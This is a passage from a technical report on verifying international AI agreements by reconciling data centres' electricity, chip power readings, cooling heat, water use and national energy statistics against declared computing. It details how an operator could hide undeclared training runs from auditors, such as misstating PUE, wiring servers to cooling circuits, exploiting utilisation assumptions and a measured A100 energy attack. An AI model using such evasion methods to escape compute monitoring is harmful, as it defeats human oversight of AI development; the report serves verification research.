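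As with electricity, the owner would probably pay for the fuel. At the Pennsylvania report's 2026 forecast of $4.05 per million British thermal units, a year's supply would cost only about $3 million before delivery charges. The purchased gas would not add to the unaccounted-for total, but the customer's record would show 219 GWh a year. That is 3,000 times the upper limit of the smallest customer band in Britain, so the generator could not pass for a house or a small shop. It could pass for a factory with a large boiler or furnace, so the auditor would have to compare the site's gas use with its claimed output.

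A utility's accounts would not include gas from the owner's well or diesel delivered by truck. To track the diesel, the auditor would need the fuel seller's records.

### Data centres with their own turbines

Until recently, a large gas supply to a data centre would have been suspicious in itself. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted four data centres with a combined 2,000 MW of on-site generation completed in the 18 months to mid-2026. Elon Musk's xAI had 1,500 MW of this near Memphis, where satellite images showed almost 60 turbines. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run one site entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for years.

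Another six projects were nearly complete, and Cleanview expected them to bring the total to 3,000 MW by the end of 2026. Its forecast for the end of 2027 ranges from 5,000 to 13,000 MW because of delays over permits and pipelines. At 40% efficiency, 3,000 MW of generation would burn about 590 million cubic feet of gas a day, or 0.7% of American consumption.

Declared turbines could also secretly power undeclared computing. An auditor might check a 1,500 MW plant's reported electricity against the gas it bought, but would need to know how efficient the turbines are. If the auditor's estimate of 40% has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the expected output has a standard deviation of 37.5 MW. Even with a perfect gas meter, the smallest diversion the auditor could reliably detect would be about 123 MW, enough for 95,000 H100s.

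Cleanview found these sites through permits, regulatory filings and satellite images, without using a gas balance. Those sources work well for companies that apply for permits and announce their projects, but would be less reliable for an operator that did neither. Even so, a row of turbines is hard to hide from a satellite, and people living near the Virginia site compare the noise to jet engines.

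## Reconciling a data centre's power with its declared computing

The operator of a declared data centre can hide computing even if it buys all its power through an accurate meter. It can run more servers than it reports and attribute the extra power to cooling. The grid's energy balance then closes, so the auditor has to work out whether the declared computing could have used that much power.

### From the utility connection to the chips

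A large data centre takes power from the utility's lines through its own transformers and switchgear. Some of it drives the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. The rest passes through a battery backup system and then distribution units to racks of servers, where each server's power supplies feed the AI chips and other components. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, which could supply servers with power that the site's meter doesn't record.

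Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power entering a facility divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, every megawatt used by computing equipment requires another 0.25 MW for cooling and electrical losses. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer engineers, the largest cloud companies have PUEs below 1.2, and multinational firms that rent out server space have PUEs below 1.4.

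Take a site that draws 1 GW at a PUE of 1.25 and contains only H100s, at 1.3 kW of server power each. It would have about 615,000 of them:

| Use of the power | Amount | How an auditor might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and electrical losses | 200 MW | The declared PUE, or meters on the server feeds |
| AI chips | 430 MW | The chips' own sensors |
| Everything else in the servers | 370 MW | Mostly by subtraction |

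The meter at the site boundary is by far the most accurate instrument in this chain. With class 0.2 equipment, the smallest diversion it could detect was 6.6 MW. Every step between the meter and the chips adds more uncertainty than the meter does.

### A small misstatement of overhead

Suppose the operator of this site declares a PUE of 1.30 when the true value is 1.25. At 1.30, a 1,000 MW supply would leave 769 MW for servers, but 800 MW actually reaches them. The difference is

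1,000 × (1/1.25 − 1/1.30) = 31 MW

which is enough for some 24,000 H100-equivalents. Nothing about 1.30 would look odd, since it lies within the normal range. Even an error of 0.01 in the PUE corresponds to about 6 MW, nearly as much as the boundary meter's minimum detectable diversion.

The auditor could ask for meters on the server feeds instead of relying on the declared figure. But an operator could produce the false PUE even with accurate meters, by wiring 31 MW of servers to a circuit labelled as cooling. The auditor would then have to check that the other 231 MW went to cooling and losses. Heat and water balances give separate evidence on this.

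Inspectors might also find the extra servers by walking through the building. Each server at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado has four H100s. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) say in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* that a standard rack typically holds 8 to 12 servers. At that density, 24,000 chips would fill 500 to 750 racks.

An honest operator's PUE also changes with the weather. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) reports 28 days of metering at a research data centre in Trieste, from the incoming lines down to individual chips. The PUE ranged from 1.25 to 1.60, largely following the outdoor temperature. At a site drawing 1 GW, that range would correspond to 625 to 800 MW of server power. Even during the researchers' short tests, the PUE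 varied between 1.35 and 1.41, a difference of about 32 MW of server power at 1 GW, as much as the false declaration.

The Trieste centre has only about 70 servers, and a large commercial site's PUE may well be steadier. Still, an auditor shouldn't apply an annual average PUE to one month's supply. Metering the total and the server feeds over the same hours gives a better figure.

PUE also hides the power used by server fans, because it counts them as computing equipment. Fans can take 5% to 15% of a server's power, or 40 to 120 MW across 800 MW of servers. If an auditor allowed for 15% and the real figure was 5%, the operator could use the 80 MW difference for undeclared chips.

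The manufacturer's power rating can mislead an auditor even more. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests of servers with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kW, that never drew more than 8.4 kW while training models. The figure of 1.3 kW per chip comes from this rating. An auditor who used it would expect 800 MW to supply about 78,000 servers, but at 8.4 kW each, the same power could supply 95,000, which is about 134,000 more chips. The auditor should therefore measure what a declared server draws when it runs the declared work before relying on the "power accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe.

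### Readings from chips and servers

AI chips have built-in power sensors that software can read several times a second. NVIDIA's documentation suggests an error of ±5%, and Vercellino and colleagues say an independent test has confirmed this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham are more cautious in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), noting that the documented figure covers two much older generations of chip and that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter on the A100, the H100's predecessor.

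A limit of ±5% is 25 times wider than that of a class 0.2 revenue meter. The smallest diversion the auditor can detect depends on whether the chips' errors are related. If any error within the limit is equally likely, each chip's error has a standard deviation of 2.9%. If every chip had the same error, the standard deviation for the site's 430 MW of chip power would be 12.4 MW, and the minimum detectable diversion would be 41 MW, or about 31,000 H100s. If the errors were independent, they would almost cancel across 615,000 chips, and the minimum would be about 50 kW, or 40 H100s.

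Chips of one model probably share some but not all of their sensor error, because they have the same sensor design and the same software to convert its signal. None of these studies measured how much they share. An auditor could find out by putting accurate external meters on a random sample of servers.

A more basic problem is that the operator controls the hardware that produces the readings. Kimpson and colleagues note that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read chips' counters. Baker and colleagues prefer meters outside the server, on the distribution unit that feeds it. Measuring each chip separately would be more precise, but manufacturers might have to redesign the server to fit a meter between each chip and its power supply.

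The Trieste measurements show how much power a reconciliation based only on the chips would leave out. Pasianotto and colleagues ran three language models on a server with eight H100s. The facility used 2.4 to 4.6 times the energy recorded by the busy chips. The multiple was highest when most of the eight chips were idle. When all eight were working, it was about 2.4 to 2.5, close to the 2.3 implied by the 1 GW example.

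Between 34% and 40% of the server's energy fell into the category "other", which includes fans, drives, memory and the switches that connect the chips. Pasianotto and colleagues calculated this share by subtraction, just as the EIA calculates national line losses, so the figures would still have added up if somebody had installed an undeclared device in the server. They also cite comparisons in which the server's own total reading deviated from external meters by about 5%.

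### Compute accounting

Power readings alone can show that a site draws roughly what its declared servers should, but not that the operator used those servers for the declared work. Compute accounting adds up the workloads an auditor has verified and compares the total with what the chips could have done in the same period, to check that the remainder is too small for a violation. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors confirm the entries, partly by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run.

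Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the sums with sensors outside the chips. The simplest counts how many hours each chip was working. Power is good evidence for this, because a busy chip is easy to tell from an idle one. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 and 696 W for one under a stress test. The auditor then converts each verified workload into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

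Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares one permitted training run of 10²⁵ operations. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the run needs 6.9 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.3 million could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations, below even the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴.

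If the operator's engineers had quietly raised utilisation to 50%, the declared run would have needed only 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would have been enough for a second run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the register would still appear to account for nearly all the chips' time.

The auditor can guard against this by assuming 50% utilisation, but then an honest operator who achieves 40% will seem to have 1.6 million chip-hours missing. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping operators reach it. Their estimates of utilisation range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software, though training runs commonly reach about 50%.

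Large sites need a much more precise utilisation figure. The 615,000 chips of the 1 GW site provide about 443 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a 10²⁵-operation run needs only 1.6% of them. If the auditor assumes 40% utilisation and the true figure is 41%, the declared work leaves 2.4% of the chip-hours free, more than enough for the run. Ordinary conditions can cause errors of this size. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training.

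Another method compares power use over time with the pattern the declared workload should produce. An auditor could learn that pattern by running the workload on similar trusted hardware. The method could fail if an operator found a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual power pattern.

### Estimating operations from power

The remaining method estimates how many operations the chips performed from the energy they used. At each moment the auditor multiplies the chips' measured power by their efficiency, and adds up the results over the period:

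operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is power in watts and *e* is operations per joule. Ten thousand H100s drawing 700 W each use about 1.8 × 10¹³ joules in 30 days. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 700 W achieves 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, so at that efficiency the 30 days of energy would support about 10²⁵ operations. However, *e* isn't a fixed property of the chip.

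An idle H100 still draws about a tenth of its full power, so a chip that works only half the time performs fewer operations per joule than one that runs continuously. An auditor who applied the full-load efficiency to such a chip would overestimate its operations by about 10%. Kimpson and colleagues measured idle power between 62.9 W and 96.2 W on a single A100, depending on whether the chip was cold or had just finished a heavy job. A difference of 33 W on each of 615,000 chips would be 20 MW.

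The energy needed for an operation varies even more. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on the A100 with different number formats, data and memory locations. A format with more bits stores each number more precisely but takes more energy to process. The energy per operation ranged 25-fold, from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit numbers that were all zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers. For 16-bit operations alone, which are commonly used to train AI models, it still varied twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

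An operator can also get more operations from each joule by lowering the chips' clock speed, because power rises faster than speed. Kimpson and colleagues estimate the effect at about a factor of 1.5. They based this on general physics because the computing centre they used did not let them set the clock.

A power reading may be consistent with several workloads of different sizes, and Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this. Suppose the readings show that one server did either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and that another did either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run the larger option on each, 400 units in all, and claim the smaller ones, hiding 200 units while still matching the readings. They propose rejecting any account in which swapping the jobs would have got more work out of the same servers, because an honest operator would normally have made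 the swap.

A different kind of error comes from repeated operations, which use energy but are usually left out of a run's declared size. Training software often recalculates intermediate results because that can be faster than storing them and fetching them from memory. If a third of the operations that the chips perform are repeats, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations actually involves 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations from the power use could not tell whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ were repeats or an undeclared second run.

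Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of operations performed to operations declared. Banning repeats altogether would give the tightest check but make training considerably less efficient. The problem largely disappears in a data centre that only runs finished models, because that work involves no repeats by default.

### How much an energy reading leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues combined these uncertainties to calculate how much undeclared computing an auditor could fail to rule out from an energy reading. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The auditor has to accept any energy total that an honest operator could have produced, including one from declared work that used an unusually large amount of energy. A cheating operator does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy saved for hidden work.

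The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As a fraction of what the chip could do at its peak speed in the declared format, the hidden work is therefore at most the smaller of

*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*c* + *b*  and  (1 − *h*) × *g*

where *h* is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term *b* allows for varying idle power, and *g* is how much faster the hidden operations run than the declared ones.

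For 16-bit declared work on the A100, *r*₁ − *r*₀ is 1.09 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit operations use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so every declared operation can free enough energy for about two hidden ones. The 8-bit operations also run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work can total 1.16 times the operations the chip could do if it spent the whole period on 16-bit work.

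This is an upper limit that assumes the operator can reach every favourable extreme at once. The hidden operations that used the least energy were also multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing. But Kimpson and colleagues built an attack on an A100 that passed the energy test while hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, so the weakness is real even if the worst case exaggerates it.

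Rerunning the declared work on the auditor's own chips lowers the limit to 0.34, because it shows how much energy that work should use. Three other A100s gave the same energy figures to within 2% to 3%, so comparisons between chips of the same model can be fairly precise. But the auditor also needs to know the clock speed, and no method of checking it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1.

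If the auditor can also assume that the hidden work resembles part of a real language model and that the chip never goes cold, the limit falls to 0.059. That is good for a single chip, but if the same fraction held for all 615,000 chips in the example, it would equal the capacity of about 36,000 of them. Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate a limit for a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

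The calculation also relies on one chip model and its built-in energy counter, and an external meter would add its own errors. It is a strong argument for using power to establish which chips were working and for how long, then requiring the operator to account for those hours with verified work.

Power readings may also help show what kind of work is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to detect a training run amid a data centre's other AI work. The smallest run they simulated took 20% of the AI load's peak power, and the test caught it every time. If AI work accounted for all the server power at the 1 GW site, 20% would be 160 MW, or about 123,000 H100s. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations would need less than a fortieth of that.

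## Checking a facility's power from its cooling

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The signals that leave a data centre carry hardly any energy, so a building that draws 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat. Measuring that heat gives an auditor a second estimate of the power going in.

Nuclear inspectors already use cooling measurements to check research reactors. These reactors make plutonium roughly in proportion to the heat they produce. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* describes a monitor that tracks the flow of a reactor's coolant and the heat it removes, and inspectors use these readings to calculate how much plutonium the reactor has made.

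### Heat in the water loop

Many large data centres carry heat away in water, which pumps circulate between the server halls and the cooling equipment. The rate at which the water removes heat is

*Q* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*

where *m* is the mass of water flowing per second, Δ*T* is the rise in its temperature, and *c* is its specific heat, the energy that warms 1 kg by one degree Celsius. For water, *c* is about 4,190 joules.

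To remove 100 MW with a 10-degree rise, the pumps have to move

100,000,000 / (4,190 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kg a second

which would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. An error of 0.1 degrees in the measured rise is 1% of 10 degrees, so it changes the result by 1 MW, or about 770 H100s. If the operator pumped twice as much water and let it warm by only 5 degrees, the same error would be 2%.

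The heat leaving a facility equals the power entering it only on average, because the water and the building store some heat. A 10,000-tonne tank that warms by one degree absorbs about 12 MWh. This averages 12 MW if the warming takes an hour but only 0.02 MW if it takes a month, so the auditor should compare totals over days or weeks.

### The accuracy of heat meters

A heat meter consists of a flow sensor, a pair of temperature sensors and a calculator that multiplies their readings. Its accuracy rules in Europe come from a standard called EN 1434. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, which drafts model regulations for governments, adopted them in OIML's *Heat meters* (2002). The permitted error is the sum of a limit for each part, and it depends on how hard the meter is working:

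| Part of a class 2 meter | Limit, in % | At a 10-degree rise and full flow |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.5 + Δ*T*min/Δ*T* | 0.8% |
| Temperature sensors | 0.5 + 3 × Δ*T*min/Δ*T* | 1.4% |
| Flow sensor | 2 + 0.02 × *q*p/*q* | 2.0% |
| Whole meter | | 4.2% |

Δ*T*min is the smallest temperature rise at which the limits apply, taken here as 3 degrees. The ratio *q*p/*q* is the largest flow the meter can handle continuously divided by the actual flow. At a 5-degree rise, the total for class 2 grows to 5.4%. Class 3 has a looser limit for the flow sensor and a total of 5.3% at 10 degrees. Countries that set a separate limit for meters already in use must set it at double these figures.

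OIML also suggested a class 1, with a flow limit of about 1% for large pipes, but postponed defining it until testing improved. In the blog post *European Standard EN1434 ensures repeatability*, the meter manufacturer Kamstrup says that nobody can make a class 1 flow sensor yet. A test rig has to be five times as accurate as the sensor, and the equipment that calibrates the rig has to be five times as accurate again, so a 1% sensor needs calibration equipment accurate to 0.04%.

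Sensors also drift. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a pair of temperature sensors change by up to 0.1 degrees in a durability test, which adds up to another 1% error at a 10-degree temperature rise. It covered only heating meters, but *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends it to cooling meters, the kind a data centre would use, with national rules applying from October 2028.

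If a heat meter's three errors are treated like an electricity meter's, as independent and equally likely to fall anywhere within their limits, a class 2 heat meter at a 10-degree rise has a standard deviation of about 1.5%. The minimum detectable diversion is then 4.9 MW on 100 MW. On the 1 GW campus it would be 49 MW, compared with 6.6 MW for the electricity metering. A real 1 GW site would need many loops, each with its own meter, and any independent errors would partly cancel.

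Field measurements are often less accurate. *Chiller Evaluation Protocol* (Tiessen, 2014) recommends a flow meter accurate to 2% and water temperature sensors accurate to 0.3°F (0.17°C). These limits give the measured heat a standard deviation of about 1.8% when the water warms by 10°C and 3% when it warms by 5°C. Inspectors might prefer clamp-on sensors, which don't require cutting into the pipe. But the 2022 edition of EN 1434 leaves out surface-mounted sensors, according to the Slovenian standards body SIST (2022), so its accuracy classes don't cover them. A standard deviation of 5% is a cautious assumption for an inspector with portable equipment.

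### Chillers and server halls

Many cooling systems have two water loops. Water in the first loop absorbs heat from the server halls. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second, warmer loop that leads to a cooling tower. The electricity that drives the chiller's compressor also ends up in the second loop, so

heat rejected = heat absorbed + compressor power

Singapore's building regulator uses this equation to test the instruments in large air-conditioning plants. The Building and Construction Authority's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023) requires auditors to take readings every minute for at least a week. They must also compare the permanent temperature sensors with a calibrated portable one and replace or recalibrate any that differ by more than 0.07°C. The code is meant for cooling that keeps people comfortable, and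 it exempts data centres from the audits it requires when an existing building changes its cooling system.

The same test would work in a data centre. Suppose the first loop absorbs 80 MW and the compressors draw 12 MW. The second loop should then carry 92 MW. If each heat meter's error has a standard deviation of 1.5%, the balance has a standard deviation of 1.8 MW, and an auditor would detect a fault of about 6 MW in either meter 95% of the time. Pumps also warm the water a little. In one of the code's examples, a pump that draws 30 kW adds 5.4 kW of heat.

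This balance mainly makes cheating harder, since an operator who lowered the reading on one loop would have to lower the other to match. It would not reveal hidden servers, because their heat passes through both loops and the equation still holds.

The first loop's reading is more useful for finding servers. In the earlier example of a 1 GW site, the operator hid 31 MW of servers on a circuit labelled as cooling. Electricity meters on the server feeds would miss them, but the server halls would give off 800 MW of heat instead of the declared 769 MW. A heat meter on the first loop would raise an alarm about four times in five with a standard deviation of 1.5%, but only about one time in five with 5%. The auditor would also have to allow for declared equipment that heats the halls, such as fans and battery systems.

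### The water balance

A cooling tower gets rid of heat mostly by evaporation. Warm water trickles down through a stream of outside air, and the part that evaporates cools the rest. Evaporating 1 kg of water takes about 2.4 million joules and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so removing 1 kWh of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 litres of water. A 100 MW site produces 2.4 million kWh of heat a day and would evaporate about 3,600 cubic metres of water.

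The site has to buy more water than that, because evaporation leaves salts behind. Operators drain some of the salty water and replace it with fresh water to prevent scale. If they let the tower's water become *C* times as salty as the supply, and *E* is the amount that evaporates, they have to drain

*E* / (*C* − 1)

When the drained water is four times as salty as the supply (*C* = 4), the site drains 1,200 cubic metres a day and buys 4,800. An auditor who has only the water bill can't tell how much of the purchased water evaporated. The same purchase would imply 89 MW of heat if *C* were 3 and 111 MW if it were 6. Metering the drain or testing the saltiness of its water would show how much evaporated.

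Weather is harder to allow for, because some of the heat warms the air directly instead of evaporating water, and that share grows as the air gets colder. By the standard equations for moist air, summer air that enters a tower at 30°C and 40% humidity and leaves at 32°C, saturated with water vapour, carries away about 1.35 litres of water per kWh of heat. Winter air that enters at 5°C and 80% humidity and leaves saturated at 20°C carries away only about 0.9 litres. The same 100 MW would evaporate about 3,200 cubic metres on the summer day and 2,200 on the winter day. An auditor who applied the summer figure in winter would conclude that the site was using 67 MW, and could overlook 33 MW, enough for 25,000 H100s.

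Operators usually publish their water use divided by the energy their computing equipment used. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.25, a site that sent all its heat to evaporative cooling towers, with the circulating water four times as salty as the supply, would use about 1.5 litres per kWh in the winter conditions and 2.25 in the summer ones. A published figure well below that range would mean that much of the heat leaves without evaporation. It would not show how much did so on any particular day, so the auditor could not calculate the site's power from its water use.

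If a site uses dry cooling, an auditor can't estimate its power from its water use. Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, so the site buys almost no cooling water whether it runs at 10 MW or 100 MW, and the auditor has to meter the heat in the loop instead. A site described as "closed-loop" may still release its heat through a cooling tower, because the term may refer only to the sealed water that passes near the chips. Some sites use both wet and dry cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identified both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, so its water use would reflect only part of its heat.

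### Cooling equipment in satellite images

An auditor who can't enter a site can still count its chillers and cooling towers from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that the cooling equipment for billions of dollars' worth of chips is hard to hide. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that data centres below roughly 50 to 100 MW may occupy existing buildings and lack these visible features.

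Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans or the floor area. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Then

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by the site's power usage effectiveness at peak load gives the facility's total power. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

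At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using an industry conversion. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because converting flow to heat requires assuming how much the water cools. The industry conversion assumes 5.6°C, but if the water cooled by 10°C, the same flow would carry about 380 MW.

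The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so its errors on new sites could be larger. They expect estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, though the product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.4 implies that a site would need about 2.4 times its declared capacity, or more than 900 MW for a site that declared 400 MW, before the test caught it 95% of the time.

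The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, which gave an unrealistic estimate of 1,500 MW. Standard Amazon buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the cooling calculation gives roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

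Even a perfect count of a site's cooling equipment would give only the most power the site could use. Operators size their cooling for hot days and may install spare units, and an ordinary satellite image can't show how fast the fans are turning. Epoch AI estimates that the 96 AI data centres it tracks have a combined capacity of 19,600 MW, including cooling, and that average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The difference between 60% and 80% is about 3,900 MW, enough for three million H100s. Satellites that detect heat might narrow the range. HotSat-2, launched by SatVu in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on working data centres.

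The upper limit is still useful against an operator who secretly brings in extra power, because the extra servers need cooling too. If a site declares 300 MW but has cooling for 400 MW, it could run up to about 100 MW of undeclared load without adding outdoor cooling equipment. Any more load would require new equipment, which a later image might show.

### Combining heat with the electricity meter

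The heat measurement is independent of the electricity meter only if the two have different sources of error and different people could falsify them. Sensors that the auditor installs, calibrates and seals meet this condition, but readings from the operator's building controls do not, even though they come from separate instruments. A water company's meter can also meet it, because another organisation runs the meter, unless the site has its own well. If an engineer has adjusted the flow sensor until the heat figure agrees with the electricity bill, the heat figure is useless as a check because the two match by construction, as the EIA's national accounts do.

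The sensors also have to cover every route by which heat can leave. The meter on the site's water loop registers a hidden cluster's heat only if the cluster uses that loop. A 3.8 MW cluster of H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, would need about 90 kg of cooling water a second if the water warmed by 10 °C. A pipe about 20 cm across could carry that much, though the cluster would also need somewhere outdoors to release the heat.

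Take the 1 GW campus again. Its electricity metering has a standard deviation of 0.2%, or 2 MW, and the auditor now adds a heat measurement with a standard deviation of 5%, or 50 MW. If both instruments measure the same power honestly, the best combined estimate weights each by the inverse of its variance, and its standard deviation is

1 / √(1/2² + 1/50²) = 1.998 MW

The heat reading gets a weight of less than 0.2%. It lowers the minimum detectable diversion of 6.6 MW by about 5 kW, the power drawn by four H100s.

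If the operator has run a cable around the meter or connected a generator behind it, the electricity meter doesn't register the extra power, however accurate it is, but the heat measurement includes it. The auditor therefore subtracts the metered electricity from the measured heat. The difference has a standard deviation of √(2² + 50²), or 50.04 MW, so the minimum detectable diversion is 165 MW.

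The gain depends on the accuracy of the heat measurement in both cases:

| Standard deviation of the heat measurement | Minimum detectable diversion if all power passes through the meter | Minimum detectable diversion if power may bypass the meter |
|---|---|---|
| No heat measurement | 6.6 MW | No limit |
| 5% | 6.6 MW | 165 MW |
| 1.5% | 6.5 MW | 50 MW |
| 0.5% | 6.1 MW | 18 MW |

A limit of 165 MW still leaves room for about 127,000 hidden H100s. The auditor would almost certainly notice the 380 MW needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if no power were diverted.

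Most of the error is systematic, so repeating the measurement would not help much. The auditor would do better to compare heat with electricity for a few weeks after inspectors have searched the site for unmetered supplies. The comparison reveals the heat meter's systematic error, which the auditor can then subtract. If the remaining uncertainty is 0.5%, the auditor can detect an unmetered load of 18 MW that starts later. But the correction would also subtract any load the inspectors had missed, so the heat measurement could no longer reveal it.

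## Looking for hidden consumption in national energy statistics

Heat meters help only after an auditor has picked a site. Before that, the auditor could search a country's published energy statistics for power that was produced but does not appear in reported consumption. However, ordinary errors in these statistics can be larger than the power use of any hidden data centre.

### How statisticians compile a national balance

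A statistics office collects figures for each fuel from producers, customs records and surveys of consumers. It calculates supply by adding production and imports, then subtracting exports and any increase in stocks. Separately, it adds up the fuel used by power stations, the energy industry's own equipment, factories, vehicles, shops and homes, plus losses. The two totals come from different records and rarely agree. Statisticians call the gap between them the statistical difference, which is the national equivalent of the town's unaccounted-for energy.

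The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, gathers these accounts and publishes them in a common format. The IEA's *Coal information* mentions one of the annual questionnaires that countries fill in. World totals for electricity in 2012, converted from the units in the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for People's Republic of China* (2015), look like this:

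| World electricity, 2012 | TWh |
|---|---|
| Generation | 22,661 |
| Recorded imports minus recorded exports | 8 |
| Used by the energy industry and heat plants | 1,941 |
| Losses | 1,866 |
| Final use | 18,888 |
| Supply minus use | −26 |

Recorded world electricity use exceeded total supply by 26 TWh. Recorded imports also exceeded exports by 8 TWh, although the two should be equal worldwide. In 2013 the trade mismatch was 35 TWh, an average of 4,000 MW, which is enough to run about three million H100s.

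These gaps are tiny relative to total supply. The electricity difference was 0.03% of generation in 2011, 0.12% in 2012 and 0.09% in 2013. Coal is harder to track, and its supply exceeded recorded use by 1.0% worldwide in 2012. The gap in China's coal account for the same year was 7.4% before the government revised its figures and 1.7% afterwards.

Even a small percentage of a large country's electricity supply is a lot of power. In a country that supplies 4,000 TWh a year, roughly as much as the United States, 1% is 40 TWh. That is an average of 4.6 GW, enough to run about 3.5 million H100s.

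### Why a small difference proves little

A statistical difference near zero can result from how the statistical office compiles its figures, as in the EIA's electricity account, which calculates line losses as the remainder.

Compilers can also adjust the inputs. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Variations of China's emission estimates*, noticed that some Chinese provinces reported a difference of exactly zero between supply and consumption. They suspect that officials changed some of the figures to get that result. An honest office might do something similar by assigning leftover coal to the sector most likely to have burned it.

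Errors can also cancel in a world total, where one country's surplus offsets another's shortfall, so the total will usually look more accurate than the national accounts behind it.

Even an honestly compiled energy balance misses consumption if the supply is also unrecorded. If an unregistered mine sells coal to an unregistered factory, neither side of the account changes. Nor does either side change if a data centre runs on its own unreported gas well.

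### China's missing coal

National energy statistics can leave out a large amount of consumption. Between 2000 and 2013, China burned far more coal than its yearbooks recorded, and the government discovered the gap through an economic census.

China's National Bureau of Statistics normally collects annual energy data from large businesses and samples of smaller ones. Every few years it runs a census meant to cover every firm in industry and services. According to Fortune (2015), the 2013 census gathered data from small factories that earlier surveys had missed. The Christian Science Monitor's *China is burning way more coal than we thought* quotes reporting that much of the newly counted coal went to heavy industry, including cement and coal chemicals, while the correction for power stations was much smaller.

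The Bureau then revised its figures back to 2000. Space Daily's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes* reports that the yearbook figure for coal use in 2012 rose from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes, or almost 17%. *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, by Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, measures the change by energy content, a better guide because the quality of coal varies. By that measure, the figure for 2013 rose by 13.6%, and those for every year since 2005 rose by 12% to 14%. The additions over the 14 years totalled 2.86 billion tonnes of standard coal.

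For 2013 alone, the extra coal contained about 2,700 TWh of heat. Burned in power stations at 40% efficiency, it would have supplied 125,000 MW, enough for 96 million H100s. That is nearly five times the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

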